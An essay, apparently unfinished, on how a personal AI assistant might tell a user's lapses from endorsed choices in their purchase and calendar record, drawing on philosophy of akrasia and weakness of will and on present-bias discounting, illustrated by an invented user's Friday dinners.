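# Telling lapses from endorsed choices in a user's behavioural record

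## A record of choices and what it leaves open

A lapse is a choice that goes against what a person judges better or has resolved to do, such as watching an extra episode at midnight or smoking a cigarette a week after giving up. An endorsed choice is one the person stands behind on considering it, including a deliberate exception to a rule. A user's behavioural record is the stored trace of their past purchases, viewing, messages and calendar entries, and the two kinds of choice can look identical in it. An order history, for example, lists the item, the price and the time, but not whether the buyer would rather not have made the purchase. This matters when an AI assistant, meaning a system with authority to choose or act for one user, uses that user's record to decide what to buy, book or cancel.

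Assistants of this sort are now consumer products. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that books travel, fills in forms, makes purchases and remembers details its user mentioned only once. OpenAI promised assistants that "get things done your way" in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026). The delivery company DoorDash is testing an agent that takes orders by text message. If a customer writes "order my usual", the agent should work out that this means the regular Friday-evening order, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026).

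In *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), Wu, Ma and colleagues write that a personal agent "must make decisions as the user would", though they admit that a user's behaviour may be inconsistent. *FingerTip 20K* (2025), a test for agents that operate a phone, gives the agent everything the user did in a similar earlier task, as a pattern to imitate.

### Revealed preference

Copying of this kind assumes that people's choices show what they prefer, an idea economists call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 so that a theory of consumer demand could start from observable purchases instead of a measure of satisfaction, which nobody had. The reasons behind a purchase hardly matter for that purpose. If crisps get cheaper and people buy more of them, the demand curve looks the same whether or not the buyers are glad afterwards. How well an assistant does its job, however, depends largely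 on whether the buyer is glad of the purchase.

There are still good reasons to take a user's choices at face value. People have to give something up to act on a preference but not to state one, so an assistant has fair reason to doubt a user who professes a love of opera but has never bought a ticket. Relying on choices also keeps the assistant from judging its user's life. And for most household purchases, such as reordering milk, the assumption that people want what they choose is right.

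An observer can't tell from a choice alone whether it is one of the safe cases. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The host doesn't know whether to refill it, because the guest may have loved the crisps or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The host means well, and in the paper's model an online platform whose only objective is its users' welfare can still make them worse off by assuming that their behaviour reveals their preferences. An assistant with no advertisers to please could make the same mistake.

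AI research often builds this assumption into its definitions. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the preferences that a system infers from behavioural patterns as reflecting the user's judgments in latent form, which treats a habit as a kind of judgment without checking whether it is one. Designers differ on how readily a system should infer preferences from behaviour. *AdaptArena* (2026) gives a web agent standing instructions to infer preferences only from the user's visible actions and to write the result as a sentence beginning with words such as "I prefer". But *Deep Personalization* (2026) instructs a desktop assistant not to treat "a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference".

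### Dana's Fridays

In this invented example, Dana plans the week's meals every Sunday, and the plan has her cooking on Friday. Over the last 26 Fridays, she ordered takeaway 18 times and cooked eight times. Her assistant can see the Sunday plans, the orders and her calendar, and it may buy groceries or order a meal. It must now arrange Friday's dinner.

At least six explanations fit Dana's 18 takeaway orders. The argument from revealed preference is that she could have cooked but picked takeaway, so she prefers takeaway on Fridays, and since this Friday is like the others, the right choice is to order takeaway. Every step of this argument can fail.

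The orders may be lapses. On Friday evening Dana may still think that cooking would be better, or at least have no good new reason to drop the plan, and order anyway. Philosophers distinguish akrasia, which is acting freely against one's better judgment at the time, from weakness of will, which Richard Holton defines as unreasonably giving up a resolution. Her Fridays could be either or both. If so, her choosing takeaway doesn't show that she prefers it, and an assistant that orders it for her automates what she is trying to stop. It would do better to have the ingredients in the fridge by Thursday, with a recipe that takes twenty minutes. Whether it may also stall when she explicitly asks for takeaway is a much harder question.

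Or Dana may be making exceptions that she endorses. Her real rule could be to cook on Fridays unless work runs past six, and work may run past six most weeks. Eighteen exceptions in 26 weeks is a lot, but she could defend each one. In this case, the assistant needs to know that she wants takeaway on late Fridays and groceries on the others. The overall rate of 69% doesn't predict what she will want on either kind of Friday.

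A change of mind would look different if the assistant checked the order of the dinners as well as the total. Suppose all eight home-cooked dinners fall in the first eight weeks, with takeaway every Friday since. Dana may have decided that Fridays are for resting, and cooking may still be in the Sunday plan only because she copies the plan from the week before. In that case, takeaway is the right dinner, and it would also help to ask her whether cooking should come off the plan, before she wastes more vegetables. But the sequence would not settle whether she changed her mind, because a new job with late hours or a slide into a habit she dislikes could produce the same one.

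Dana may also have switched from cooking to takeaway because of a shock or missing information. Perhaps the train was late, the oven broke, or on Sunday she did not yet know about Friday's five o'clock meeting. Cooking was the best plan given what she believed on Sunday, and takeaway was the best response to what had happened by Friday, so she need not think either choice was a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a walker who takes the long way round and may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. An observer who ignores this false belief will misjudge what the walker wants. Early information would help Dana here. An assistant that compares the plan with her calendar on Sunday can suggest cooking on Thursday instead. If she is already stuck on a train on Friday, it should order the food.

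If Dana's orders came from a compulsion, they would no longer be free choices in the ordinary sense. If she has an eating disorder, for example, she may be unable to hold back in the way that someone who merely lapses could have. Copying her orders might do real harm, but suggesting the twenty-minute recipe wouldn't address the problem either, and reminding her of the plan could add shame to a bad evening. She would need help from people, and about the most an assistant could do is make that help easier to reach and avoid encouraging the pattern. Eighteen takeaways are very weak evidence of a compulsion, though. Plenty of contented people order more than that, and an assistant that diagnosed users from their orders would insult most of the people it was trying to protect.

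Dana may also never have sincerely meant to cook. Perhaps she shares the calendar with a partner who likes to see home cooking on it, or a dietician asks for a weekly menu and she supplies one. In that case revealed preference gives the right answer, and an assistant that defended the Sunday plan would be holding Dana to a commitment she never made. It should order the takeaway and leave the calendar entry alone, since deleting it might embarrass her. But repeated failure to follow through is weak evidence of insincerity, because people make the same New Year's plan year after year and mean it each time.

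The 18 orders need not all have the same explanation. Nine could be lapses, five endorsed exceptions, and four the result of late trains. The assistant has to decide about one particular Friday, and it cannot infer which kind of Friday this is from a judgement about Dana's character.

### Forecasting Dana and acting for her

"What will Dana do?" and "what would Dana want done?" are easy to confuse because they have the same answer for milk. Wu and colleagues seem to confuse them. They want an agent that decides as the user would, and in one of their examples a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. They suggest that the agent should look for a later departure before it changes the meeting. But suppose this user has skipped the last four such meetings. To decide as the user would, the agent would now have to cancel the meeting, even though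 keeping the promise requires moving the flight.

A system can forecast Dana's dinners perfectly and still often arrange ones she would not want. A forecast of "takeaway" every week would have been right on 18 of the 26 Fridays. Suppose a more sophisticated system, with data on the weather, her meetings and the hour she left work, gets all 26 right and arranges whatever dinner it forecasts. If Dana endorses every one of her choices, the system gives her the dinner she would want on all 26 Fridays. If all 18 takeaway orders were lapses, it does so on only eight, or 31%. In that case, arranging a home-cooked meal every week would have given her the dinner she wanted on all 26 Fridays, though it would have been wrong as a forecast on 18. The forecaster's score is perfect in both cases because it compares forecasts with what Dana did and takes no account of what she would want.

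Evans and colleagues make the same point with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

In a longer example, *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) imagines a "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. He never runs out of milk, but he also can't resist Doritos, which he used to limit by buying only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, and he eats far more Doritos than he wants to. Its makers had promised that it would learn his preferences, but it learned what he would eat instead. Kleinberg et al. call inferring a person's state of mind from their behaviour an inversion problem, and they argue that more data alone will not solve it. That seems right for Dana, at least if the extra data are of the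 same kind. Records of another hundred Fridays would give a better estimate of how often she orders takeaway, but they would not show how often she wishes she hadn't.

Copying past choices can also make the record less reliable as evidence. Once the assistant places the order, a nineteenth takeaway enters the record, although Dana did not choose it. If she eats what arrives, as most people would, the record slowly fills with dinners the assistant picked, and the assistant's forecasts appear more and more accurate.

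Asking for approval is of limited help in telling lapses from endorsed choices. Meta has Muse check with its user before it makes a purchase, which is a sensible guard against unwanted orders. But if a message offers Dana the usual at seven on Friday evening, she is tired, hungry and on the sofa, much as she may have been when she placed the other 18 orders. Her yes could be a lapse or an endorsed choice, just as those orders could, and she might well have said no to the same question on Sunday.

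Research on AI delegation can confuse lapses with endorsed choices in the way it scores an AI. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares past choices with written instructions as ways of briefing an AI, and scores the AI by how many of a person's own later choices it predicts. For small bets on lotteries, that score is probably a reasonable proxy for how well the AI serves the person. But Ellis and Huang chose some of the lottery pairs to bring out well-known inconsistencies in how people treat risk, and an AI that reproduces a subject's inconsistency gets credit for a correct prediction.

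The assistant should not simply obey the Sunday plan. A person planning on Sunday can be vain, too strict, or bad at remembering how a Friday feels, so someone still has to decide which Dana's preferences should count. In the model behind the party example, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the forward-looking, long-run self as the person's actual ones, but they present this as a perspective they have adopted, not as a finding.

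The assistant therefore needs evidence beyond the count of 18, and four signals might provide some. A stated resolution, such as Dana telling the assistant on Sunday that she means to cook on Friday even if she is tired, sets a standard by which a later order can count as a lapse. Regret, if it appears on Saturday morning and not only when the bill comes, suggests that the order went against something she cares about. In commitment behaviour, such as deleting the delivery app on Thursday night, she gives up some of her later freedom to protect the plan. Endorsement on reflection is the judgement she reaches when she considers the order calmly and knows the relevant facts.

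## Akrasia, broken resolutions and changes of mind

The four signals can separate lapses from endorsed choices only if it is clear what a lapse goes against. Akrasia goes against the person's judgment at the time, while weakness of will, in Holton's sense, goes against an earlier resolution. Akrasia is a much older idea, and some philosophers since Plato have doubted that it is possible.

"Better judgment" here means a person's verdict about which option is best overall, even if that verdict is a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) uses three choices to show why this verdict matters. Julie picks an option that she knows costs more, and Jimmy picks one that he judges less healthy. Neither choice is puzzling, because other considerations can outweigh price or health. Joseph, however, picks one option while convinced that another is better all things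 considered. His verdict already takes into account everything he thinks relevant, so it is hard to see why he would choose against it.

### Davidson's definition

Donald Davidson set the terms of the modern debate in 1970. By his definition, Dana orders a takeaway akratically (his word was "incontinently") if three things are true:

- (a) she orders it intentionally;
- (b) she believes that she could do something else instead, such as cook;
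- (c) she judges that cooking would be better, all things considered.

Condition (a) rules out accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* give the example of a parent who has decided to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, but whose arm hits the switch during a sneeze. The equivalent in an order history would be an accidental tap on "reorder". Condition (b) concerns what Dana believes. If she wrongly thinks the fridge is empty and she has no way to cook, her order isn't akratic, even though the fridge holds a week's vegetables.

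Davidson was certain that people act akratically. But he also found two principles very plausible, and together they seem to make it impossible:

- P1: If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either of them.
- P2: If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

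Suppose Dana judges on Friday evening that cooking would be better than ordering. P2 implies that she wants to cook more than she wants to order. She believes she is free to do either, so P1 implies that she will cook if she intentionally does either. It follows that she never intentionally orders a takeaway while judging that cooking would be better.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". Dana starts with conditional judgments, such as that cooking is better in light of the cost and that takeaway is better in light of how tired she is. These don't contradict each other, because each compares the options in only one respect. She can then judge that cooking is better in light of all her considerations together. Davidson argued that this judgment is still conditional, because it compares the options relative to a body of reasons. Dana may never reach the unconditional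 judgment that cooking is better. The encyclopedia compares her to Hercule Poirot, who can see that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it.

P2 is about the unconditional judgment and condition (c) is about the conditional one, so Dana can meet all three conditions without breaking either principle. According to Davidson, she is still irrational because she violates the principle of continence, which requires acting on what one judges best in light of all the available reasons. Dana has a reason to order, since she is hungry and the food is good, but she has no reason she would accept for ordering *rather than* cooking.

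Michael Bratman's example of Sam is a difficulty for this solution. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are plainly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

To keep P1 and P2, Davidson has to say that Sam has reached only the conditional judgment, but nothing in the story suggests that. Unlike Poirot, Sam isn't waiting for more evidence, and he seems to have concluded outright that abstaining is better. Tenenbaum, in a survey for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, lists Bratman among the philosophers who think that people can act against an unconditional judgment too. They are probably right, since Sam's evening sounds ordinary. But the case depends entirely on what Sam tells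 his friend. Someone who saw only the empty bottle could not tell whether he had acted against his judgment or had thought the wine was worth the headache.

### Hare and revealed preference

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare would have said that Sam doesn't really think it best to abstain. His is the closest view in philosophy to revealed preference, though he argued for it, while economists mostly adopt theirs as a working assumption. He held that judgments about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct, so they have to answer the question "What shall I do?" Only something like a command to oneself ("let me cook") answers it. Anyone who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out when the time comes, if she can. So on Hare's view, if Dana could have cooked on Friday and didn't, she did not sincerely judge that she ought to.

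Hare thought that what Dana judged best *follows* from what she did, provided she was able to do otherwise. This is stronger than saying that actions are good evidence of judgments. If he was right, an assistant could deduce her judgments from her order history alone, except for the evenings when she was unable to cook.

Hare allowed two explanations for apparent akrasia. The person may have been psychologically unable to do otherwise, as he thought Medea was. Or she may have used "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the respected ones, would say she ought to. Both happen, and both have already come up as explanations of Dana's Fridays, where she may be acting under a compulsion or may have written the menu only to please a dietician. But they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert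 at a college dinner where there was one portion for each guest. He gave in to temptation without snatching or gobbling, "with calm and even with finesse", so loss of control doesn't explain what he did. Lip service might explain it, if he privately saw nothing wrong with taking a second portion. But nothing about the dinner suggests that he thought this, and a defender of Hare could insist on it only because the theory requires it.

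Hare had a serious worry about the alternative view, that judgments about what is best have no special tie to action. If that were true, failing to do what one thinks best should seem no odder than failing to pick up the roundest stone on a beach, but it does seem odder. That view would also be as bad for an assistant as Hare's own, because a user's choices would then carry no information about what the user judges best.

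Alfred Mele takes a position between the two. He accepts that evaluations normally affect motivation, but says that the strength of a desire may not match how highly the person rates its object, for instance because the reward is close at hand. That seems right. A choice is therefore decent evidence of a judgment when nothing tempting is nearby, as when someone reorders washing powder, and weaker evidence when they order a pizza that will arrive in twenty minutes.

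### Holton's broken resolutions

Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) sets the puzzle about judgment aside. Holton imagines an akratic man, who is convinced that he ought to give up meat but goes on eating it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steaks, most people would also call him weak-willed. But if he cheerfully admits the inconsistency and says he never intended to stop, his behaviour is odd, and perhaps culpable, but Holton doesn't think it is weak-willed.

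The difference lies in the resolution, which for Holton is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary desires she expects to have later. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, gives a resolution two parts, an intention to do something and a second intention not to drop the first when the contrary desires arrive. "Cook on Friday, even if I'm tired" has both parts, while "Cook on Friday" has only the first. Someone who drops an ordinary intention because a different restaurant now appeals to her is at worst fickle.

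Weakness of will is the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. The definition includes "unreasonable" because some resolutions deserve to be dropped. Holton's example is a man who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. After a day, his thirst is far worse than he expected. Drinking at that point wouldn't be weak-willed, and refusing to drink would just be stubborn. The desires must also be the reason for giving up, so a runner who misses her evening run because she broke a leg that morning has not been weak-willed.

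Akrasia is choosing against a judgment one holds at that moment. Weakness of will is choosing against an earlier resolution, and the person may feel no conflict when she acts. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019), a reply to Holton, argues that akrasia is still the more basic failure because people make resolutions to deal with it. That may well be why people make them, but both ideas are still necessary because either failure can occur without the other.

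### Four Fridays

In all four cases in the table, Dana's Sunday plan is to cook, and her order history shows that she ordered a curry at 7:04 on Friday.

| | Against a resolution | Not against a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Against her judgment at the time** | On Sunday Dana resolved to cook even if she was tired. On Friday she still thinks cooking would be better, and orders. *Akrasia and weakness of will.* | Dana thinks on Friday that cooking would be better, but she never resolved to do it. The plan was a list of ideas. She orders. *Akrasia only.* |
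| **In line with her judgment at the time** | Dana resolved to cook even if she was tired. On Friday she is tired, decides that takeaway is better after all, and orders. *Weakness of will only, if giving up was unreasonable.* | Dana put cooking in the plan to use up some leeks. On Friday she would sooner have a curry, and sees no reason not to. *A plain change of mind.* |

The lower-left cell needs the most care because it also includes blameless cases. Suppose Dana resolved to cook even if she was tired, but on Friday her sister arrives in tears and wants noodles. Dana drops the resolution because of her sister, not the tiredness it was meant to withstand, and few people would call that unreasonable. An endorsed exception belongs in the lower-right cell if her resolution allowed for it from the start, as "cook unless work runs late" does.

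The upper-right cell can include strong-willed people. In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao explores the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgment. For example, Dana might have promised herself a takeaway every Friday, come to think it a bad idea, and ordered one anyway despite a strong temptation to cook.

Ordinary usage doesn't follow either definition neatly. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) divided 97 people among four stories, in which the main character went against a judgment, a resolution, both or neither, and asked whether the character displayed weakness of will. When a dieter ate doughnuts against both his judgment and his plan, 74% agreed. Agreement was 50% when a character went against only a judgment, and also 50% when a character went against only a resolution. When a character went against neither, 63% disagreed.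 These results count against Holton's earlier claim that the everyday idea is purely about resolutions, and against Mele's view that either kind of conflict is enough. May and Holton concluded that the everyday idea is a cluster, in which each feature makes people readier to apply the term but neither is sufficient.

Their other two experiments are a problem for anyone who wants people to label lapses. In the second, which used 274 students and a story about skydiving, the average answer for a character who acted against both his judgment and his resolution was only "neither agree nor disagree". In the third, the character always gave in against his judgment and his resolution, but in some versions he went out for pizza and a film and in others to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant teenagers. Agreement was about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when he went to pick fights.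 So if a developer paid people to mark the lapses in a set of purchase histories, the labels would probably reflect what the labellers disapproved of as well as what the buyers had judged or resolved. For example, labellers might mark a Friday bottle of vodka as a lapse but not a Friday curry, even if both buyers had broken the same resolution.

### Rationalised lapses

Alison McIntyre's work on weakness of will shows how easily a person can move from the upper-left cell to the lower-left one. Dana has resolved to cook but arrives home tired. She could order takeaway while admitting that cooking would be better. Or she could decide that takeaway is the sensible choice tonight because she has had a hard week and rest matters more than vegetables. If she comes to believe this, her action agrees with her judgment and she is no longer akratic, but tiredness has still led her to break her resolution.

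McIntyre points out that if akrasia were always the graver fault, people would have an incentive to rationalise, since they would no longer be akratic once they changed their judgement. She thinks someone who gives in but stays clear-headed about her reasons has usually done better than someone who persuades herself that giving in is right. In both cases an attempt at self-management has failed, which McIntyre counts as a defect in the person's reasoning, though she doesn't think it makes every such act irrational. The water-drinker's reasoning had this sort of defect too, but sticking to his plan would have been worse.

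Rationalising also removes the conflict that an observer would look for. It makes Dana's yes at seven on Friday even less informative, because she would say it sincerely and give reasons, just as she would if she had reconsidered properly. Holton's test is whether the new belief is a rationalisation triggered by the desires the resolution was supposed to defeat. That is the right question, but the answer depends on what caused her change of mind, which Dana herself may not know. Timing helps somewhat, since a belief that rest matters more than vegetables is suspicious if she forms it every Friday at seven and has dropped it by Saturday lunch.

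Different kinds of lapse call for different help, a point the philosopher Edmund Henden makes about drug users in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will*. People who keep revising their resolutions need ways to avoid the cues and thoughts that lead them to reconsider. People who judge that they should stop, but never resolve to, need help turning the judgment into a commitment. For Dana, the first problem might call for muting the delivery app's offers on Friday afternoon, and the second for a conversation on Sunday about whether she means to cook.

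### Compulsion

Both definitions assume that the person could have done otherwise. Philosophers have usually separated weakness from compulsion by asking whether the person could have resisted the desire, which is very hard for an observer to know. Gary Watson drew attention to the person's aim. Someone acting on an ordinary desire is trying to satisfy it, while someone acting compulsively is only trying to make it go away. August Gorman has developed this idea using cases that include Tourette syndrome and addiction. On Gorman's account, if a weak-willed person reflected on the desire at that moment, she would give it at least a little weight for some purpose other than getting rid of it. A man who pours a drink partly because he wants to relax is weak-willed by this test. If he pours it only to stop the craving, he acts compulsively, even if he could have held out for another hour.

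This account has the advantage of not depending on what the drinker could have done in other circumstances. But it distinguishes weakness from compulsion by the purpose of the drink. The same drink at the same time of night can serve either purpose, and many drinks presumably serve both.

The distinction matters most in addiction, and experts disagree about it. In *The concept of akrasia as the foundation for a dual systems theory*, Heather treats addiction as an extreme form of akrasia, in which people do what they know is bad for them and have previously resolved to give up. That would put addiction in the upper-left cell of Dana's table.

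Henden thinks that addicts typically have neither lost their free will nor shown ordinary weakness. He argues against lost free will by citing a treatment that pays people in vouchers for drug-free urine samples, usually taken three times a week. The vouchers grow in value with each clean sample and drop back to the starting value after a failure. People who receive them are significantly more likely to stay abstinent than people who have only counselling, which would be hard to explain if their desires were literally irresistible. He argues against ordinary weakness by defining a weak-willed person as someone who hasn't made the effort that would be enough for most people. Many addicts try harder than that and still fail.

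Part of this dispute is about words. An addict who struggles and fails can satisfy all three of Davidson's conditions, because none of them mentions effort. Henden's objection applies to the everyday idea of weakness, which carries blame. Heather can keep the word "akrasia" if he drops the blame. (Harry Frankfurt used addicts to raise a separate question, whether a person wants to have the desire that moves her.)

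They could still disagree about what goes on in an addict's mind at the moment of use, and the evidence on this is thin. Henden admits that it is very difficult to tell whether addicts in general still judge that they should abstain at that moment or have changed their minds. Some relapses look like habits set off by a familiar place, with little judgment involved. Other people struggle against the drug even while taking it. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg, in *Addiction*, add that a person may behave compulsively without feeling any conflict, and that one reason may be a tendency to rationalise. An assistant therefore can't treat a user's apparent contentment as proof that a repeated purchase is harmless.

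### When the act is wiser than the judgment

A person's better judgment can itself be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't do it. In judging what he ought to do, Huck gives great weight to the property rights of the woman who owned Jim and leaves out his own affection for Jim. Philosophers use the term "inverse akrasia" for doing the right thing against one's better judgment.

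In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but whenever she reviews the decision, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should carry on. Her talents don't suit the career, and she is very unlike the people who thrive around her. One day she quits on impulse. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because although quitting conflicts with one of her beliefs, it fits many of her other beliefs and desires. On this view, a person's judgment about what is best is "just another belief". *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage in which Arpaly says that following this judgment can sometimes be much more irrational than acting against it.

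The traditional reply is that Emily's reasoning is still defective, however well things turn out, because she reached a conclusion about what she had most reason to do and then ignored it. This seems true and compatible with most of what Arpaly claims, since Emily can have reasoned badly and still left for good reasons. The remaining dispute is whether a person's own verdict has special authority over her other attitudes, and Emily's story probably won't change the mind of anyone who already thinks it does.

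A passage quoted in *acting rationally* (2019) makes clear that Arpaly is not advising people to defy their best judgments. Such advice would be hard to follow, because if Emily came to see that she ought to quit, quitting would be her best judgment. An assistant is in a different position because it can notice things that the user leaves out. Suppose Dana believes that she should cook on Fridays because her mother thought takeaways were for lazy people, but the Friday takeaway curry is the only meal of the week that her teenage son eats at the table with her. If an assistant defended her judgment, she would lose that meal with him.

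It could mention the son. Acting on its own view of what Dana really has reason to do would be much riskier, because almost any lapse can be explained as a choice made for good reasons the person hadn't recognised, and a delivery company would have a motive to explain lapses that way every week.

### What the record would have to contain

Hare's theory requires little beyond the record, only what the person did and whether she was able to do otherwise. Every other account requires facts about Dana that an order history doesn't contain. To call the order akratic under Davidson's definition, the assistant would have to know that she believed she could cook and that at 7:04 she judged cooking to be better. The Sunday plan is at best evidence of what she judged on Sunday. If she had changed her mind by Friday, the order would not be akratic.

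To tell a lapse from a compulsion, the assistant would need to know what Dana was trying to achieve by ordering, or how hard she had tried not to. Her record can give a little evidence of whether she was able to resist. If she stops ordering whenever the delivery fee goes up by two pounds, her desire is probably not irresistible. To identify inverse akrasia, the assistant would need to know whether her judgment had taken account of everything that mattered to her, and even a complete transcript of her thoughts on Friday evening might not show this.

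Lapses as Holton defines them are the most likely to leave a trace, because people often write their resolutions down or tell someone about them, though how far to trust such statements is a separate problem. A calendar entry that reads "cook" doesn't show whether Dana was making a resolution or just planning a meal. If she told the assistant on Sunday that she meant to cook even if she was tired, it would have a record of both her intention and the inclination she meant to resist. It would still have to find out whether she gave up on Friday because she was tired or because her sister came over. If she gave up because she was tired, someone would have to judge whether that was unreasonable. More data about her Fridays could inform that judgement but not settle it.

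## Present bias and choices made in advance

Economists mostly study a pattern that an observer can see without knowing what Dana judges at 7:04 on Friday. She chooses one thing ahead of time and something else when the time comes. They usually explain this by present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now. Present bias would explain how Dana could sincerely plan on Sunday to cook and then abandon the plan by Friday, even if nothing about the dinner had changed.

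### Discounting

People generally want pleasures sooner and chores later. Economists represent this by giving each future cost or benefit a weight that shrinks with the delay. Under exponential discounting, a benefit of size *u* that arrives in *t* days is worth this much today:

δᵗ × *u*

Here δ (delta) is a positive number no greater than 1. If δ is 0.9, each day of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or next month. The relative weight of two dates then depends only on the gap between them, which stays the same as they approach. So if, on Sunday, an exponential discounter prefers to cook on Friday, she will still prefer to cook when Friday comes, unless something else changes. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that no other form of discounting guarantees this.

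Under hyperbolic discounting, the same benefit is worth

*u* ÷ (1 + *kt*)

where *k* sets how steeply the value falls. With *k* = 1, waiting from today until tomorrow halves a benefit, but waiting from the tenth day until the eleventh removes only about 8% of what is left. George Ainslie, who studied self-control in pigeons as well as people, did much to establish this curve as a description of behaviour.

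*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows how present bias can undo a plan. Joining a gym has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

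Most economists now use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. It values a stream of costs and benefits at

*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

where *u*₀ arrives now and the rest arrive later. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968 in a paper on national saving, and David Laibson took it up in the 1990s. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), used it to study procrastination and temptation, and coined the term "present-biased preferences". If β (beta) is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, everything that isn't happening now loses the same extra fraction of its value.

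### Dana's Friday in numbers

Suppose Dana has no ordinary impatience (δ = 1) and her β is 0.7. Cooking takes 5 units of effort on Friday evening and gives her 6 units of benefit later, in money saved and leftovers for Saturday. Ordering takeaway counts as zero.

- On Sunday, cooking is worth 0.7 × (6 − 5) = 0.7, so she plans to cook.
- On Friday, cooking is worth 0.7 × 6 − 5 = −0.8, so she orders.

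On Sunday the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and a worthwhile plan still looks worthwhile. By Friday the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still discounted. The same reversal happens for any β below 5/6 (about 0.83), because 6β is then less than 5. With a β of 0.9, she would value cooking at 0.4 on Friday and would cook.

The threshold depends on how close the decision is. If the burden of cooking were 5.8, a β of 0.95 would be enough to make Dana order. If the burden were 5 and the later benefit 20, she would cook unless her β fell below 0.25. A slight present bias can therefore overturn her marginal plans week after week without affecting those with a large payoff, so a string of takeaways is poor evidence that she would also give up a course of physiotherapy.

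An observer needs to see both Sunday's plan and Friday's order to tell Dana apart from someone with no present bias who expected only 4.2 units of benefit from cooking. That person would also value cooking at −0.8 on Friday, but she would have valued it at −0.8 on Sunday too, and so would never have planned to cook.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

A naive agent doesn't foresee her own later present bias, while a sophisticated agent foresees it correctly. With a β of 0.7, both order on Friday, but they behave differently on Sunday. A naive Dana expects to cook and buys leeks. A sophisticated Dana would like her Friday self to cook but knows that she won't, so she may skip the leeks and write "takeaway" in the plan. Her plan then matches her order, and an assistant that searched only for broken plans would find nothing. (She is also the one with a reason to restrict her later choices in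 advance.)

Knowing about one's own present bias helps with unpleasant tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a naive person can put off such a task repeatedly, always expecting to do it tomorrow, and that even a very small present bias can make this harmful. A sophisticated person knows they will be just as tempted to delay tomorrow, so they are more willing to do the task now.

Sophistication can do harm when the choice is about a treat. Suppose Dana, whose β is still 0.7, has a cheese that she can eat only once. It would give her 6 units of pleasure this Friday, 8 next Friday and 10 the Friday after. If she is naive, she compares 6 now with 0.7 × 10 = 7 and waits. Next Friday she compares 8 with 7 and eats it. If she is sophisticated, she knows this Friday that she would give in next Friday, so waiting is worth only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. She therefore eats the cheese this Friday and gets 6 units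 of pleasure, the least of the three amounts.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly sophisticated and partly naive about their self-control. Some pay to stay at places that will restrict their eating, which only someone who foresees their own lapses would want, but many smokers keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) cites a laboratory experiment by Augenblick and Rabin in which people seemed to understand less than a quarter of their self-control problem. If that holds outside the laboratory, most people's plans are sincere but too optimistic.

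### How present bias differs from akrasia

If Dana is present-biased, she may judge at 7:04 that ordering is best. Cooking is worth −0.8 by the weights she has then, and if those weights express her judgment, she follows it by ordering and isn't akratic. She may still be weak-willed in Holton's sense if she resolved on Sunday to cook even if she was tired.

But β might describe only how strongly the sofa attracts her, and on Mele's view that attraction need not match her judgment. Dana could judge that cooking is worth 6 − 5 = 1 while her motivation to cook is −0.8, and ordering would then be akratic. The formula predicts that she orders curry in both cases because it has no separate term for judgment. Economists usually treat the person at each date as a separate agent with her own preferences, so their models describe a conflict between Sunday's Dana and Friday's but leave open whose preferences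 should prevail.

Akrasia can also occur without present bias. Someone who stays up polishing a report she already judges good enough is giving up rest now for a later benefit, whereas with a strong present bias she would have gone to bed.

### Snacks, films and groceries

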